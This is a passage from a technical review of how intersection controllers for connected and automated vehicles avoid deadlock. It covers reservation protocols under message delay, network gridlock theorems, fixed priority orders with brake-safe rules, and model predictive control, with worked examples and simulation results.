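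In a simulation with 300 vehicles in ten minutes, the improved version used 0.4% of the original's computing time. With 500 vehicles in ten minutes, it needed about 0.22 seconds of computing time per vehicle. DICA gave shorter average trips than an optimised traffic light in light and medium traffic, but its advantage shrank at 500 vehicles. Lu and Kim explain that in heavy traffic DICA may alternate between cars from different roads, which makes more of them stop, whereas a green light lets several cars follow each other through.

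They also ran 10,000 vehicles through the simulated intersection, and all of them got across. This is a useful check on the program, but the simulated cars followed their plans exactly, as the proof assumes. If a confirmed westbound car broke down in NE, every later plan that used NE would fail. Other cars might already be inside the intersection by then and could block one another where they stopped.

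Lu (2018), in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic*, suggests enlarging each car's rectangle by the greatest error the car might make in following its plan. The simulated cars were 5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, so a margin of half a metre on every side would increase the rectangle from 9 to 16.8 square metres. This margin would cover small errors but not a breakdown, and Lu and Kim left car failures to future work.

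There is little physical evidence of how well cars keep to such plans. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers have evaluated intersection management by roadside infrastructure mainly in simulation. Its tests used five connected model cars, then four connected cars and one driven by a person. In the second test, the system went back to managing the connected cars by priority after the human-driven car had crossed. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) also demonstrated coordinated crossing without signals or stops. Both show that such coordination can work outside a simulator, but tests with a few model cars are weak evidence for a guarantee meant to cover every possible sequence of arrivals.

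### Late and lost messages

DICA's proof assumes that every message arrives correctly and on time. Theorem 1 is also vulnerable to lost messages, because it relies on cars repeating their requests after they receive a refusal. A car that never received its refusal might never send another request.

In *Delay-Aware Design, Analysis and Verification of Intelligent Intersection Management*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2017) describe how delays can disrupt a simple protocol of requests and confirmations. In one example, the manager confirms a car's request at 1 second, but the message takes 4 seconds to arrive. By then the manager has confirmed another car's request, so it may be dangerous for the first car to go. Making the manager wait for the first car would avoid this danger, but if the confirmation never arrived, the manager would wait forever. A car whose request was lost could also wait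 forever for an answer.

Their protocol, for an intersection with one lane in each direction, puts a time limit on each of these waits. Messages expire after a set time, and a car that gets no answer sends its request again. Each confirmation gives the car a window in which it may enter, and a car that cannot arrive within it must stay out. The manager uses cameras or road sensors to detect whether the car has entered, and moves on if it has not.

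Zheng and colleagues checked the protocol with UPPAAL, a program that explores every state a timed model can reach. This check covers every combination of delays the model allows, not just a sample as in a simulation. They identified three timing conditions.

- No message takes longer to arrive than its expiry time.
- A car waits at least twice the expiry time before asking again, because its request and the answer may each take that long.
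- The manager waits for a confirmed car at least until the car's window closes.

The researchers used UPPAAL to verify that, when these conditions hold, every car that sends a request eventually enters, and cars from different directions are never in the intersection at the same time. They found deadlocks in the model when messages took longer than the expiry time, and in a separate traffic simulation after removing the protocol's handling of delays.

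The printed formulas for the first two conditions show only that each is necessary for avoiding deadlock, not that it is sufficient. The guarantee that the system avoids deadlock comes from the separate check that each car eventually enters.

Extending the protocol to several lanes introduced new problems. *Design and Analysis of Delay-Tolerant Intelligent Intersection Management* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one car cannot enter an empty intersection. The manager sends confirmations once a second, the car repeats its request once a second, and messages take 0.1 seconds.

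1. The manager confirms the car's latest request.
2. At the same moment, the car sends a new request.
3. The confirmation arrives 0.1 seconds later, but the car ignores it because it answers an older request.
4. A second later, the same thing happens again.

The researchers call this a deadlock, though it is closer to a livelock, since the car and the manager keep responding to each other. They solve it by letting a car accept any confirmation for its current visit if it can arrive within the window. Requests also no longer expire, and the manager keeps each one until it confirms the car or receives a newer request from it.

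The manager can confirm a whole queue at once, but only if it includes the front car. All the cars in the group get the same window, which closes at

*T*<sub>H</sub> = *t* + *D* + *kg*,

where *t* is the present time or the front car's expected arrival time, whichever is later, *D* is the longest possible message delay, *k* is the number of cars and *g* is the time allowed for each. With a delay limit of 4.1 seconds and three seconds per car, the window for three waiting cars lasts 4.1 + 9 = 13.1 seconds. If none of the cars received its confirmation, conflicting traffic could wait that long for nothing.

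Zheng and colleagues prove that this protocol is free of deadlock by ruling out circular wait. A car at the front of its lane waits only for confirmed cars whose routes conflict with its own. If such cars were waiting for each other in a ring, every car would be confirmed and would conflict with the next, which is impossible because the manager never confirms two cars with conflicting routes at the same time. The proof covers pairs of cars, but the same argument works for longer rings.

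This rule is more restrictive than Dresner and Stone's protocol, which lets cars with crossing routes be in the intersection together if they use each zone at different times. The new protocol still performed well in simulation. The researchers sent 1,200 vehicles through a network of nine intersections and compared the protocol with three kinds of traffic light that adapt to queues. The table gives average travel times when messages arrive without delay. For the lights, it shows the best result of the three kinds.

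| Cars per second at each entrance (north–south, east–west) | Best adaptive lights | Reservation protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 71.0 s | 61.4 s |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 122.1 s | 91.2 s |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 150.8 s | 121.7 s |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 160.2 s | 145.9 s |

The researchers then added random message delays averaging up to two seconds. Travel times rose only a little for average delays of up to half a second, and no deadlocks or collisions occurred at any setting. However, the simulator capped delays at 4.1 seconds, the limit the protocol was designed for, so the simulations could not show what happens when a delay exceeds that limit. At the highest setting, the cap would have affected about one message in seven.

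According to the protocol, a car that receives its confirmation too late should stay out of the intersection and send a new request. A jammer that delayed every message could therefore keep all the cars at their stop lines, though they would not collide.

The proof of liveness also does not cover exit lanes that never empty. Under the protocol, a confirmed car must not enter if its exit lane is full. This rule keeps the intersection clear, but whether the exit lane empties depends on the next intersection.

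### From one intersection to a road network

To study whole networks, Au and colleagues divide the roads into positions, each with room for one car. Arrows show which positions a car could move to next. Cars enter the network at sources and leave it when they reach a destination.

In this model, a *hard gridlock* is a group of occupied positions whose possible next positions are all in the group too. No car in the group can move, whatever its destination. According to Theorem 2, this cannot happen if the interior of the network is strongly connected, meaning that every position in it can be reached from every other.

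The proof assumes that a hard gridlock exists and derives a contradiction. Because the network is strongly connected, a path leads from any car in the gridlock to a destination. The model removes every car that arrives, so the destination is empty and cannot be in the blocked group of positions. The path must therefore leave the group. But every next position from inside the group is also inside it, so the path can never leave.

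Au and colleagues conclude that hard gridlock should be rare, because most real road networks are strongly connected. However, their theorem counts a free position as a way out even if it leads away from the car's destination, so the result is of little help to drivers. The theorem also assumes that destinations are always empty, but a real exit may lead to a full car park or a queue on the next road.

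Under Theorem 3, every car will reach its destination if four conditions hold. The theorem does not rule out a ring of cars on fixed routes, which Au and colleagues call a *soft gridlock*.

1. Every car follows a fixed route of finite length.
2. Every traffic control is *open*, which means that a car that keeps trying to enter a free position eventually gets permission.
3. Every contest for a position is *fair*, so a car that keeps competing for it eventually gets it.
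4. No ring of blocked cars ever forms.

Traffic signals, stop signs and the batch policy with locking satisfy the second condition. The first come, first served policy does not, because it could refuse the alley car forever. Giving a contested position to the car that has waited longest would satisfy the third condition.

Au and colleagues prove the theorem by starting with any car and following the line of cars it is waiting for. Without a ring, the line cannot return to a position it has already passed, so it must end at a car with a free position in front of it. In the longest possible line, the cars fill the whole interior of the network, so the last car's next position must be a destination. Destinations are always free, so that car eventually moves.

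The proof then works backwards to shorter lines. If another car takes the free position first, the line becomes longer, and the argument for longer lines shows that the position will become free again. Since the position keeps becoming free, the open control and the fair contest eventually let the waiting car in. Each car behind it can then advance in the same way. Every route is finite, so every car reaches its destination.

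The fourth condition assumes that rings do not form, although they are the deadlocks that most need preventing. The theorem is still useful because it shows that if the controls are open and fair, rings are the only remaining obstacle for cars on fixed routes. It does not show how to prevent them. If cars could enter an intersection only when they had space to exit, the intersections around a full city block would stay clear for cross traffic, but the cars at the front of the queues could still be waiting for space on one another's roads.

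Theorem 4 relaxes the first and fourth conditions by allowing cars to change their routes. A ring can then form and dissolve, provided no group of cars ever blocks every position any of them might choose. The controls must still be open and the contests fair. Each car must also make progress towards its destination without going in circles, and must eventually take a suitable position if it keeps becoming free. Au and colleagues suggest laws requiring automated cars to choose another route if they are stuck for too long, but leave open how to prevent the larger blockages.

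One method comes from research on factory vehicles. In *On the liveness of guidepath-based, zone-controlled dynamically routed, closed traffic systems*, Roszkowska and Reveliotis study vehicles that stay permanently on a network of tracks where each zone can hold only one vehicle. They call the system live if every vehicle can keep reaching every zone indefinitely.

The main practical result concerns networks with fewer than *Z* − *b* − 1 vehicles, where *Z* is the number of zones and *b* is the number of bridges, zones whose removal would split the network. A network of 12 zones with no bridges meets this condition with up to ten vehicles, which leaves at least two zones free. To change from one loop of track to another, a vehicle needs a free zone in its own loop, so that the vehicles there can move round until it reaches the junction, and another in the loop it is joining. With only one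 free zone in the network, vehicles may be able to circulate within a loop but not leave it.

To avoid deadlock, vehicles need free zones and must also be able to reach an arrangement in which loops they can move around, joined by shared or empty track, connect the whole network. Roszkowska and Reveliotis propose a supervisor that allows only such arrangements, or ones from which a single vehicle's moves can restore one, which a computer can check quickly. Like the Banker's algorithm, the supervisor may refuse harmless moves, but the researchers had no efficient way to identify all the safe moves.

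The method requires control over vehicles that a city does not have. A factory supervisor can limit the number of vehicles, choose their routes and move an idle one out of the way. To do the same on city streets, a traffic authority would have to hold cars back at the edge of the network and send some on detours.

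## Fixing the passing order in advance

A reservation covers particular times, so a car that brakes for a pedestrian can miss it. An intersection manager can avoid this by fixing only the order in which cars cross and letting each car choose its own speed. The second car to use a zone then waits until the first has cleared it. Gregoire (2014), in *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots*, works out which orders lead to deadlock and gives a rule for accelerating and braking that keeps cars in the assigned order. The manager can take the order from any existing planning method, since every collision-free timetable implies an order.

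### The coordination space

The theory assumes that each car follows a fixed path and never reverses. One number describes each car's progress, such as the distance its front bumper has travelled. The coordination space has one axis for each car, so a single point gives the progress of all of them. The space is a flat diagram for two cars and a cube for three. As the cars drive, the point moves forward along one or more axes and never goes back.

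Some points in the diagram represent collisions. Suppose a northbound and an eastbound car, each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, are both going straight. Their paths share a conflict zone 2 metres square. To clear it, a car has to travel 7 metres, the width of the zone plus the car's own length. If each car reaches the zone after 20 metres, they collide whenever both positions are between 20 and 27 metres. This blocked region is a square with sides of 7 metres.

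The point has to go round the square on one side, where the northbound car crosses first, or the other, where the eastbound car does. To make the northbound car go first, the manager extends the blocked region to cover every point where the eastbound car is past 20 metres and the northbound car has not yet reached 27. Most of these points involve no collision, but all of them would break the order.

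Extending the region also prevents deadlocks in which two cars have both edged too far forward. *Optimal cooperative motion planning for vehicles at intersections* (Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle, 2013) illustrates this with two round vehicles on paths that cross at right angles. Suppose each is 4 metres across and has stopped with its centre 2.9 metres short of the crossing point. The centres are 4.1 metres apart, so the vehicles have not touched, but either would hit the other after moving forward about 15 centimetres. With a fixed order, the second vehicle has to keep its centre at least 4 metres back until the first reaches the crossing point.

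Many combinations of speeds fit the same order. *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle, 2013) proves that two ways of crossing have the same order exactly when one can change gradually into the other without a collision along the way. The manager can therefore choose the order separately from how the cars choose their speeds. There can still be many combinations to choose from, because *n* cars form up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 conflicting pairs, each with two possible orders. Eight cars whose paths all cross form 28 pairs, which gives 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, combinations.

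### Which orders avoid deadlock

A priority graph has one node per car and an arrow from car A to car B when A must pass their shared conflict zone first. An order is feasible if all the cars can cross while following it. Gregoire proves three results about feasibility.

- Every priority graph without a cycle is feasible. The manager can list the cars so that all the arrows point down the list, and the cars can cross one at a time in that order.
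- A graph with cycles is feasible if and only if, for each cycle, no point of the coordination space lies in the extended blocked regions of all its arrows.
- If an order is feasible, cars that keep to it can never reach a position from which they cannot all finish.

The last result means that deadlock depends on the passing order, not on the cars' speed. A manager that picks a feasible order before any car enters therefore prevents deadlock, provided that the cars follow that order.

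The four-car ring illustrates the test for cycles. Suppose the four zones are 4 metres wide and side by side, the cars are 5 metres long, and each car's position is the distance from its stop line to its front bumper. A car enters its second zone at 4 metres and clears its first at 9. If each car has priority in the zone it reaches first, the arrows run from northbound to eastbound to southbound to westbound and back to northbound. The arrow from northbound to eastbound means the eastbound car cannot go past 4 metres until the northbound car reaches 9, and the other arrows work the same way. The point where every car is at 5 metres lies in all four extended regions, so the order is not feasible. If the cars follow it, they all stop at 4 metres and wait for each other.

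The same cyclic order becomes feasible if there is enough road between the zones. With a gap of 6 metres, a car clears its first zone at 9 metres and enters its second at 10. No car can be past 10 metres and short of 9 at once, so no point lies in all four regions. Each car crosses its first zone and waits in the gap, where it blocks no other car. This order has a safety margin of half a metre, which is how far each car could be out of position without causing trouble. A gap of exactly 5 metres would leave no margin. Gregoire describes a similar case in which four vehicles have to slide against each other to get through, and suggests that such an order should not count as feasible in practice.

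Reversing all four arrows gives the order in which no car can leave its stop line, and no gap can rescue it.

A cycle is also impossible when three paths meet at one point. If A passes the point before B, and B passes it before C, then C cannot pass it before A. Geometrically, the position where all three cars are at that point lies in the blocked region of every pair, and therefore in every extended region. Choosing which car goes first in each of the three pairs gives eight combinations. Two are cycles, and the other six are the possible orders of the three cars. A cyclic order can work if the paths instead cross in pairs at well-separated points.

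The priority graph is simpler than the resource conflict graph used to check schedules, because each pair of cars has only one arrow. If two cars share several zones, the same car must therefore go first in all of them. This rules out the earlier deadlock in which a northbound car went first in SE and an eastbound left-turning car went first in NE. The proofs also assume that each pair has a single, convex blocked region. Gregoire and colleagues note in their optimal-planning paper that this excludes some real cases, such as opposite left turns, although they expected the extension to be easy.

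### Choosing an order

If cars could start and stop instantly, the best way to follow a given order would be for each car to drive at full speed and stop only where going further would break the order. Gregoire proves that no other way of following the order would put any car further along at any moment, even if the other cars slowed down to help it. This minimises both the average exit time and the time when the last car leaves, but only for that order. Finding the best order means comparing exponentially many orders.

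The optimal-planning paper offers a shortcut in which each car drives as fast as it can and, when two cars contend for a zone, the first to arrive gets priority. If that would make the priority graph infeasible, the other car goes first. When the manager requires a graph without cycles, at least one of the two choices always works, because if each choice would complete a cycle on its own, the graph must already have contained one.

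For continuous traffic, Gregoire's manager gives each newly admitted car the lowest priority, so no cycle can form, just as none can in DICA. It admits a car only if the car could cross at full throttle behind every car already admitted. Like DICA, it must also admit cars in lane order.

Gregoire acknowledges that this policy, like first come, first served, can starve a car in an alley. A car waiting for admission therefore needs a separate guarantee, such as the batch policy's locking rule.

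### Braking early enough

Real cars cannot stop instantly, so the second car has to start braking before it reaches the boundary of the extended blocked region. A state is brake-safe if all the cars could brake fully from it without colliding or violating the passing order.

At each time step, a car simulates a worst case in which it accelerates as hard as it can for one step and then brakes fully, while every car with priority over it brakes fully from the start. If this would break the passing order or cause a collision, the car brakes now. Otherwise it may accelerate.

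Suppose an eastbound car has to give way to a northbound car that has stopped short of their shared zone. The eastbound car is travelling at speed *v*, the time step is *τ*, and the car can accelerate at *a* and brake at *b*. To accelerate, it needs a distance to the boundary of at least

*d* = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*b*.

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for a step of 0.5 seconds, it would cover 5.25 metres and reach 11 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it would then need 11² ÷ 10 = 12.1 metres to stop, for a total of 17.35 metres. The table shows such a car's progress from 20 metres before the boundary, assuming the northbound car stays where it is and the speed limit is at least 12 m/s.

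| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 10.0 | 17.35 | Accelerate |
| 0.5 | 14.75 | 11.0 | 20.15 | Brake |
| 1.0 | 9.88 | 8.5 | 13.53 | Brake |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 6.0 | 8.15 | Brake |
| 2.0 | 3.88 | 3.5 | 4.03 | Brake |
| 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 1.15 | Accelerate |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.15 | Brake |

With this rule, the car stops in time, but the ride would be uncomfortable. Gregoire and colleagues advise against using the rule directly in most cases. They suggest treating its output as the maximum acceleration and using an optimiser to choose a smoother value below it.

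A car can come closer than 17.35 metres without braking if the car ahead of it in the order is about to clear the zone. Suppose the northbound car is moving at 10 metres per second and has 6 metres left to clear. Even if it brakes fully, it will clear the zone in 0.74 seconds. An eastbound car 12 metres from the boundary would cover only about 7.7 metres in that time, so it may accelerate.

The rule keeps the cars brake-safe from one step to the next. If the eastbound car brakes, it does what the previous brake-safe check assumed, and the northbound car is at least as far forward as that check assumed. If the eastbound car accelerates, it has already checked the worst case. Moving the northbound car forward or the eastbound car back never creates a conflict, because the northbound car goes first. For the same reason, any car can brake harder than the rule requires, at any time, without breaking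 the order. For example, a car can stop for a pedestrian without the manager having to plan again.

Each car can run the check itself if it knows the order and the positions and speeds of the cars with priority over it. The total computation grows with the square of the number of cars. Gregoire also extends the rule to bounded measurement and control errors by assuming the worst combination of them. In the first line of the table, if the car might be half a metre further forward and half a metre per second faster than measured, the distance it needs rises from 17.35 to about 19.2 metres.

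### Why every car gets through

A car that always brakes is also brake-safe, so liveness needs its own proof. Gregoire's proof applies when the priority graph has no cycle.

1. At least one car has no arrow pointing to it, since otherwise the graph would contain a cycle.
2. That car never has to give way, so the rule always tells it to accelerate, and it leaves in finite time.
3. Among the cars that remain, at least one now has no arrow from another remaining car. It accelerates until it leaves, and so on until all the cars have gone.

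The argument also gives a rough limit on the wait. With the figures above, a car starting from rest 36 metres before its exit takes 6 seconds to leave, and it may wait up to half a second for its next time step. Four cars with no more than 36 metres to go would therefore all be out within 26 seconds, even if they crossed one at a time.

The proof assumes that the cars start in a brake-safe state, keep to their paths and accelerate whenever the rule allows it. It also assumes that the order stays fixed and that nothing outside the model, such as a full exit road, stops a car. Gregoire and colleagues show that the result still holds if one or all of the cars brake unexpectedly for a limited number of steps. When the braking ends, the cars are still brake-safe, so the proof applies from there.

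### What the simulations tested

*Robust multirobot coordination* reports nine simulations of three round vehicles on three crossing paths. One run had no disturbance, four had one vehicle braking unexpectedly, and four had all three braking. The braking began at step 25 and ended between steps 30 and 45, and a vehicle needed 20 steps to reach full speed from rest. The vehicles took noticeably different courses through the coordination space but kept the same order in all nine runs. The paper also reports a version with eight vehicles. These simulations illustrate the theorem, but they are too few to add much evidence beyond the proof.

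*Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle, 2013) measured delay with an earlier version of the braking rule. Vehicles arrived at random on four paths. When traffic on each path was at 10% of the maximum density, crossing traffic lengthened the average journey by less than 15%.

That result is weak evidence about how a deadlock-free order affects performance, because the simulation did not use one. It gave priority to whichever vehicle reached a conflict first, without checking for cycles. The researchers acknowledge that this can cause deadlock, though very rarely in light traffic, and they did not report results for denser traffic because those simulations would have needed a better way of assigning priorities.

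### Cars with human drivers

Human drivers cannot see the priority graph. Qian, Gregoire and colleagues (2014), in *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection*, extend the method to these drivers by assuming only that they obey traffic lights, stay in their lane and keep a safe distance from the car in front. That distance must cover the driver's reaction time and any difference in braking distance. For example, suppose a driver at 12 metres per second follows a car at 8 metres per second, and both cars brake at 4 m/s². If the driver takes one second to react, the gap must be at least 22 metres, because the driver covers 12 metres while reacting and needs 10 metres more than the other car to stop.

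Roadside sensors detect each human-driven car and send a request on its behalf. The manager gives it a green light in either of two cases:

- Every car with priority over it is on the same path or has already cleared the zone where their paths cross.
- It belongs to a *virtual platoon*, a line of cars on one path behind an automated leader, with no outside car placed between them in the order.

In a platoon, the automated car gives way where the priority graph requires it. The drivers behind it cannot overtake, so they also follow the graph, even though they don't know about it.

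This leaves some road space unused, because a human driver with no automated car to follow has to wait at the red light until the zone is clear, whereas an automated car can approach while another is still crossing and time its arrival for the moment the zone clears.

Qian and colleagues tested the system in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with four roads of three lanes each. In one demonstration, 88% of the randomly generated cars were automated, and the human-driven ones could stop suddenly inside the intersection, but no collisions occurred. In separate ten-minute runs, making 5% of the cars human-driven did not significantly increase the average travel time.

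According to the paper's abstract, the original system is free of collisions and deadlocks, and the extension keeps these properties. However, the paper's lemma and theorem prove only that no collision occurs. A liveness proof like Gregoire's might be possible, since a platoon acts like a single car in the order. It would have to assume that drivers move off when the way is clear, because a driver who stays stopped in a conflict zone blocks every later car that needs to cross it.

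### When the first car is slow or breaks down

The main drawback of a fixed order is that cars may wait beside an empty zone. If the northbound car has priority and stops 30 metres short of the intersection for 20 seconds, the eastbound car may lose nearly 20 seconds too, although it needs only a fraction of that time to cross. The delay then spreads along the arrows to cars that have to wait for the eastbound one. A reservation manager could have given the slot to another car.

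If the northbound car breaks down permanently, the liveness proof no longer applies, because the proof assumes that the first car in the order keeps accelerating. Cars waiting for the northbound car are stuck until the manager changes the order.

A new order must not contain a cycle. Suppose the northbound car goes before the eastbound and southbound cars, and the eastbound car goes before the southbound one. Reversing only the order of the northbound and southbound cars would create a cycle, with the northbound car waiting for the southbound, the southbound for the eastbound, and the eastbound for the northbound. Moving the broken-down car to the end of the order, along with any cars stuck behind it in their existing sequence, avoids this because no other cars then have to wait for it.

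The cars also have to be able to follow the new order. A northbound car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, so if it is 8 metres from the zone it can no longer give way. The manager can check whether the current state is brake-safe under the new order. If it is, and the new graph has no cycle, the proofs of safety and liveness apply again from that moment. Reordering doesn't help if a car has broken down inside a zone that the others need.

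Frequent changes bring back the risk of starvation, because a car that is repeatedly moved to the end of the order may never cross. The sequence in which cars receive a change also matters. If the eastbound car receives priority before the northbound car receives the message to give way, both may enter. The manager should wait for the northbound car to confirm that it will give way before releasing the eastbound one. A car whose radio has failed cannot send that confirmation, so the manager would need another way to make sure that it will not start moving again.

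## Model predictive control

Once the crossing order is fixed, each car still has to choose its speed. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several seconds ahead by optimisation, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. This gives a smoother ride than Gregoire's braking rule, which switches between full acceleration and full braking. In some designs the optimisation also chooses the crossing order. MPC handles limits on speed, acceleration and spacing well, but a car can have a valid plan at every step and still never cross, because standing still is usually a valid plan.

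### A simple crossing problem

Suppose a northbound car and an eastbound car share one conflict zone. For each car, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the position of the front bumper at step *k*, *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the speed, *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is the acceleration that the controller chooses, and *τ* is the length of a step. The car moves according to

*p*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *p*<sub>*k*</sub> + *v*<sub>*k*</sub>*τ* + ½*u*<sub>*k*</sub>*τ*² and *v*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *v*<sub>*k*</sub> + *u*<sub>*k*</sub>*τ*.

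A valid plan has to meet three constraints.

- Speed and acceleration stay within their limits: 0 ≤ *v*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub> and −*b* ≤ *u*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *a*.
- The cars never use the zone together. If *t*<sub>in</sub> and *t*<sub>out</sub> are the times when a car enters and leaves it, then either *t*<sub>out</sub>(north) ≤ *t*<sub>in</sub>(east) or *t*<sub>out</sub>(east) ≤ *t*<sub>in</sub>(north).
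- When the plan ends, the car has either cleared the zone or stopped outside it. This is the terminal condition.

Among the valid plans, the controller picks the one with the lowest cost, for example

*J* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [(*v*<sub>ref</sub> − *v*<sub>*k*</sub>)² + *r u*<sub>*k*</sub>²] *τ*.

The first term penalises driving below the target speed *v*<sub>ref</sub>, and the second penalises hard acceleration and braking. The weight *r* sets the balance between them. Qian, Gregoire and colleagues (2015), in *Decentralized model predictive control for smooth coordination of automated vehicles at intersection*, used a target of 8 metres per second and a weight of 6. A plan's horizon is the length of time it covers.

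The controller needs the terminal condition because it plans only as far as the horizon. Without this condition, a plan could end with the car halfway across the zone, and at a later step the controller might have no way to avoid an approaching car.

### Valid plans that never cross

Recursive feasibility means that if the controller finds a valid plan now, it will find one at every later step. The usual proof reuses the previous plan. *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution* (2022) drops the first step, which the robot has just carried out, and adds a step at the end in which the robot stays where it is. *CIAO* (2020), an MPC method for robots among predictable moving obstacles, relies on a similar assumption, that the robot can stay stopped at its final position indefinitely.

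Recursive feasibility guarantees safety, but liveness needs a separate argument. A car waiting at its stop line satisfies the assumption behind the recursive feasibility proof, because it can keep planning to stand still indefinitely. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) proves recursive feasibility but leaves open whether the vehicle settles onto its intended path, which is harder to prove when there are obstacles.

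A short horizon can keep a car waiting at an empty intersection. Suppose the northbound car is 4.5 metres long and has stopped with its front bumper at the edge of a 10-metre zone. It has to travel 14.5 metres to clear the zone. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes

√(2 × 14.5 ÷ 2) = √14.5 ≈ 3.81 seconds.

With a 3-second horizon, the car can plan to travel at most ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 metres. Any plan that enters the zone therefore ends inside it, which breaks the terminal condition. The only valid plan is to stay put. At the next step the car is in the same place with the same horizon, so it never enters.

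The same controller can take a moving car through the intersection. A car approaching at 8 metres per second that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop. At the last point where it could still stop at the line, it has 22.5 metres to go (8 to the line and 14.5 beyond it), which takes 2.8 seconds at a steady speed and fits within the horizon. A test in light traffic could miss the fault, because the fault appears only after something has made the car stop at the line.

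Lengthening the horizon to 4 seconds makes crossing possible, but the controller will choose to cross only if the cost is lower than that of waiting. With a target speed of 8 metres per second, the cost of standing still for 4 seconds is 8² × 4 = 256. The cost of accelerating fully for 4 seconds is about 85 for low speed plus 16*r* for effort. With *r* = 6 the total is about 181, so the car goes. With *r* = 20, every plan that clears the zone in time has a cost above 280, so the car stays where it is. Raising *r* to make the ride smoother could therefore keep the car from moving.

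Another remedy is to check separately that the car can still reach its goals. In *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) calculate the sets of states from which a car can reach each goal on its route, and keep the car inside those sets. They use a simplified model for this long-range check and leave the detailed path to a planner with a shorter horizon. They prove safety and liveness for the one car they control, and test the system on small car-like robots. The only intersections they consider are all-way stops, where a rule already decides who goes first.

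Recursive feasibility is hard to guarantee among road users who do not cooperate. *SANDO* (2026), a planner for unknown surroundings with moving obstacles, has no such guarantee, because a stopping place that is clear until the end of the horizon may not be clear afterwards. In simulations and hardware tests, it often found a new path before the old one ran out. A vehicle that fails to find a new path in time is safer at a stop line than in the middle of a conflict zone.

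### Two cars that both wait

A long horizon does not help if two cars are each waiting for the other. Suppose both cars have a 10-second horizon and have stopped at the edge of the zone, and each predicts that the other will set off at once. Each plans to wait 3.8 seconds for the other to clear the zone, then take another 3.8 seconds to cross. Both plans meet the terminal condition because each ends with its car on the far side after 7.6 seconds.

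But each car carries out only the first step of its plan, which is to wait. Half a second later, neither has moved, so each again predicts that the other will set off at once and plans to follow 3.8 seconds later. This repeats at each update, so the planned crossing is always 3.8 seconds away. A 20-second horizon would give the same result.

This is the mutual yielding described earlier, with an optimiser in place of a fixed time margin. If each car instead predicted that the other would stay put, both would set off together and have to brake, which could lead to a livelock.

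A central controller that plans for both cars is less prone to deadlock because it can compare the two crossing orders directly. In a symmetrical case the orders are equally good, but with a long enough horizon and a moderate weight on effort, both are better than leaving both cars at rest. The controller only has to choose one, and as soon as the chosen car moves, its order becomes the better one. However, some optimisation software searches by making small improvements to a first guess, and may not find either order if that guess is symmetrical. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, attributes deadlocks in MPC planners to such local minima, which are plans that no small change can improve although a very different plan would be better.

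### Giving one car permission to cross

*An MPC-Based Approach to Provable System-Wide Safety and Liveness* (Kim and Kumar, 2014) adds coordination rules to each car's own planner. The planner accounts for the states of nearby vehicles, the speed limit, and the car's acceleration and braking limits. Two rules coordinate vehicles with one another, and a third coordinates them with the infrastructure. An algorithm orders the vehicles by their current properties. An earlier version, *Collision free autonomous ground traffic* (Kim, 2013), covered single-lane roads, multi-lane roads and intersections.

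At an intersection, the order determines where each car's plan has to end. In *Optimal Coordination of Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, Hult, Zanon and colleagues (2019) allow a car to cross only if no vehicle with higher priority occupies its future path. If the car may cross, Kim and Kumar's terminal condition requires its plan to end beyond the intersection. Otherwise, the plan has to end before the intersection.

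This removes the standstill between the two cars above. If the northbound car has priority, its plan has to finish on the far side, so it can no longer plan to stand still. The eastbound car's plan has to finish at the stop line. With a 3-second horizon, however, the northbound car would have no valid plan from rest, so a practical controller would have to plan further ahead or use a different end point.

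Kim and Kumar prove safety and liveness for the whole traffic system when all vehicles are autonomous, use the MPC planner and follow the coordination rules. The proof would therefore not cover a car that breaks down after receiving permission. A later paper, *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* (2018), uses MPC in traffic that includes human drivers. It establishes safety on single-lane and multi-lane roads but leaves intersections to future work.

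*Collision Free Autonomous Ground Traffic*, which presents the approach, describes simulations comparing the approach's throughput at an intersection with that of an all-way stop. An all-way stop is an undemanding baseline in heavy traffic because it makes every car start from rest. In the example above, a car starting from rest occupies the zone for 3.8 seconds, while one already travelling at 8 metres per second occupies it for 1.8 seconds. As with the batch policy, the case for liveness depends on the proof rather than the simulations.

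### MPC under a fixed passing order

Qian and colleagues instead take the priority graph as given and use MPC only to choose speeds. They replace the terminal condition with a requirement that each car remain brake-safe with respect to every car that has priority over it. They prove that a car's planning problem has a solution whenever the car's current state is brake-safe.

A car with top priority may enter the zone even if its plan ends before it has cleared the zone, because the others have to wait for it anyway. This avoids the short-horizon standstill. The researchers used a horizon of ten 0.4-second steps, or 4 seconds.

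To plan well, a car has to predict how the cars ahead of it in the priority order will move. Ideally, the cars would plan in that order, each sending its plan to the next, but this takes time and many messages. Two methods that need less time and communication have been tested. One assumes that the cars with priority keep their present speed. In the other, those cars share the plans they made at the previous step.

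The simulation had three cars, all starting at 8 metres per second. The first had no other car to wait for and lost no time under any method. The table gives the results for the other two.

| | Full throttle or full braking | MPC, constant-speed prediction | MPC, shared plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second car, delay | 6.4 s | 6.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Third car, delay | 2.3 s | 4.0 s | 3.8 s |
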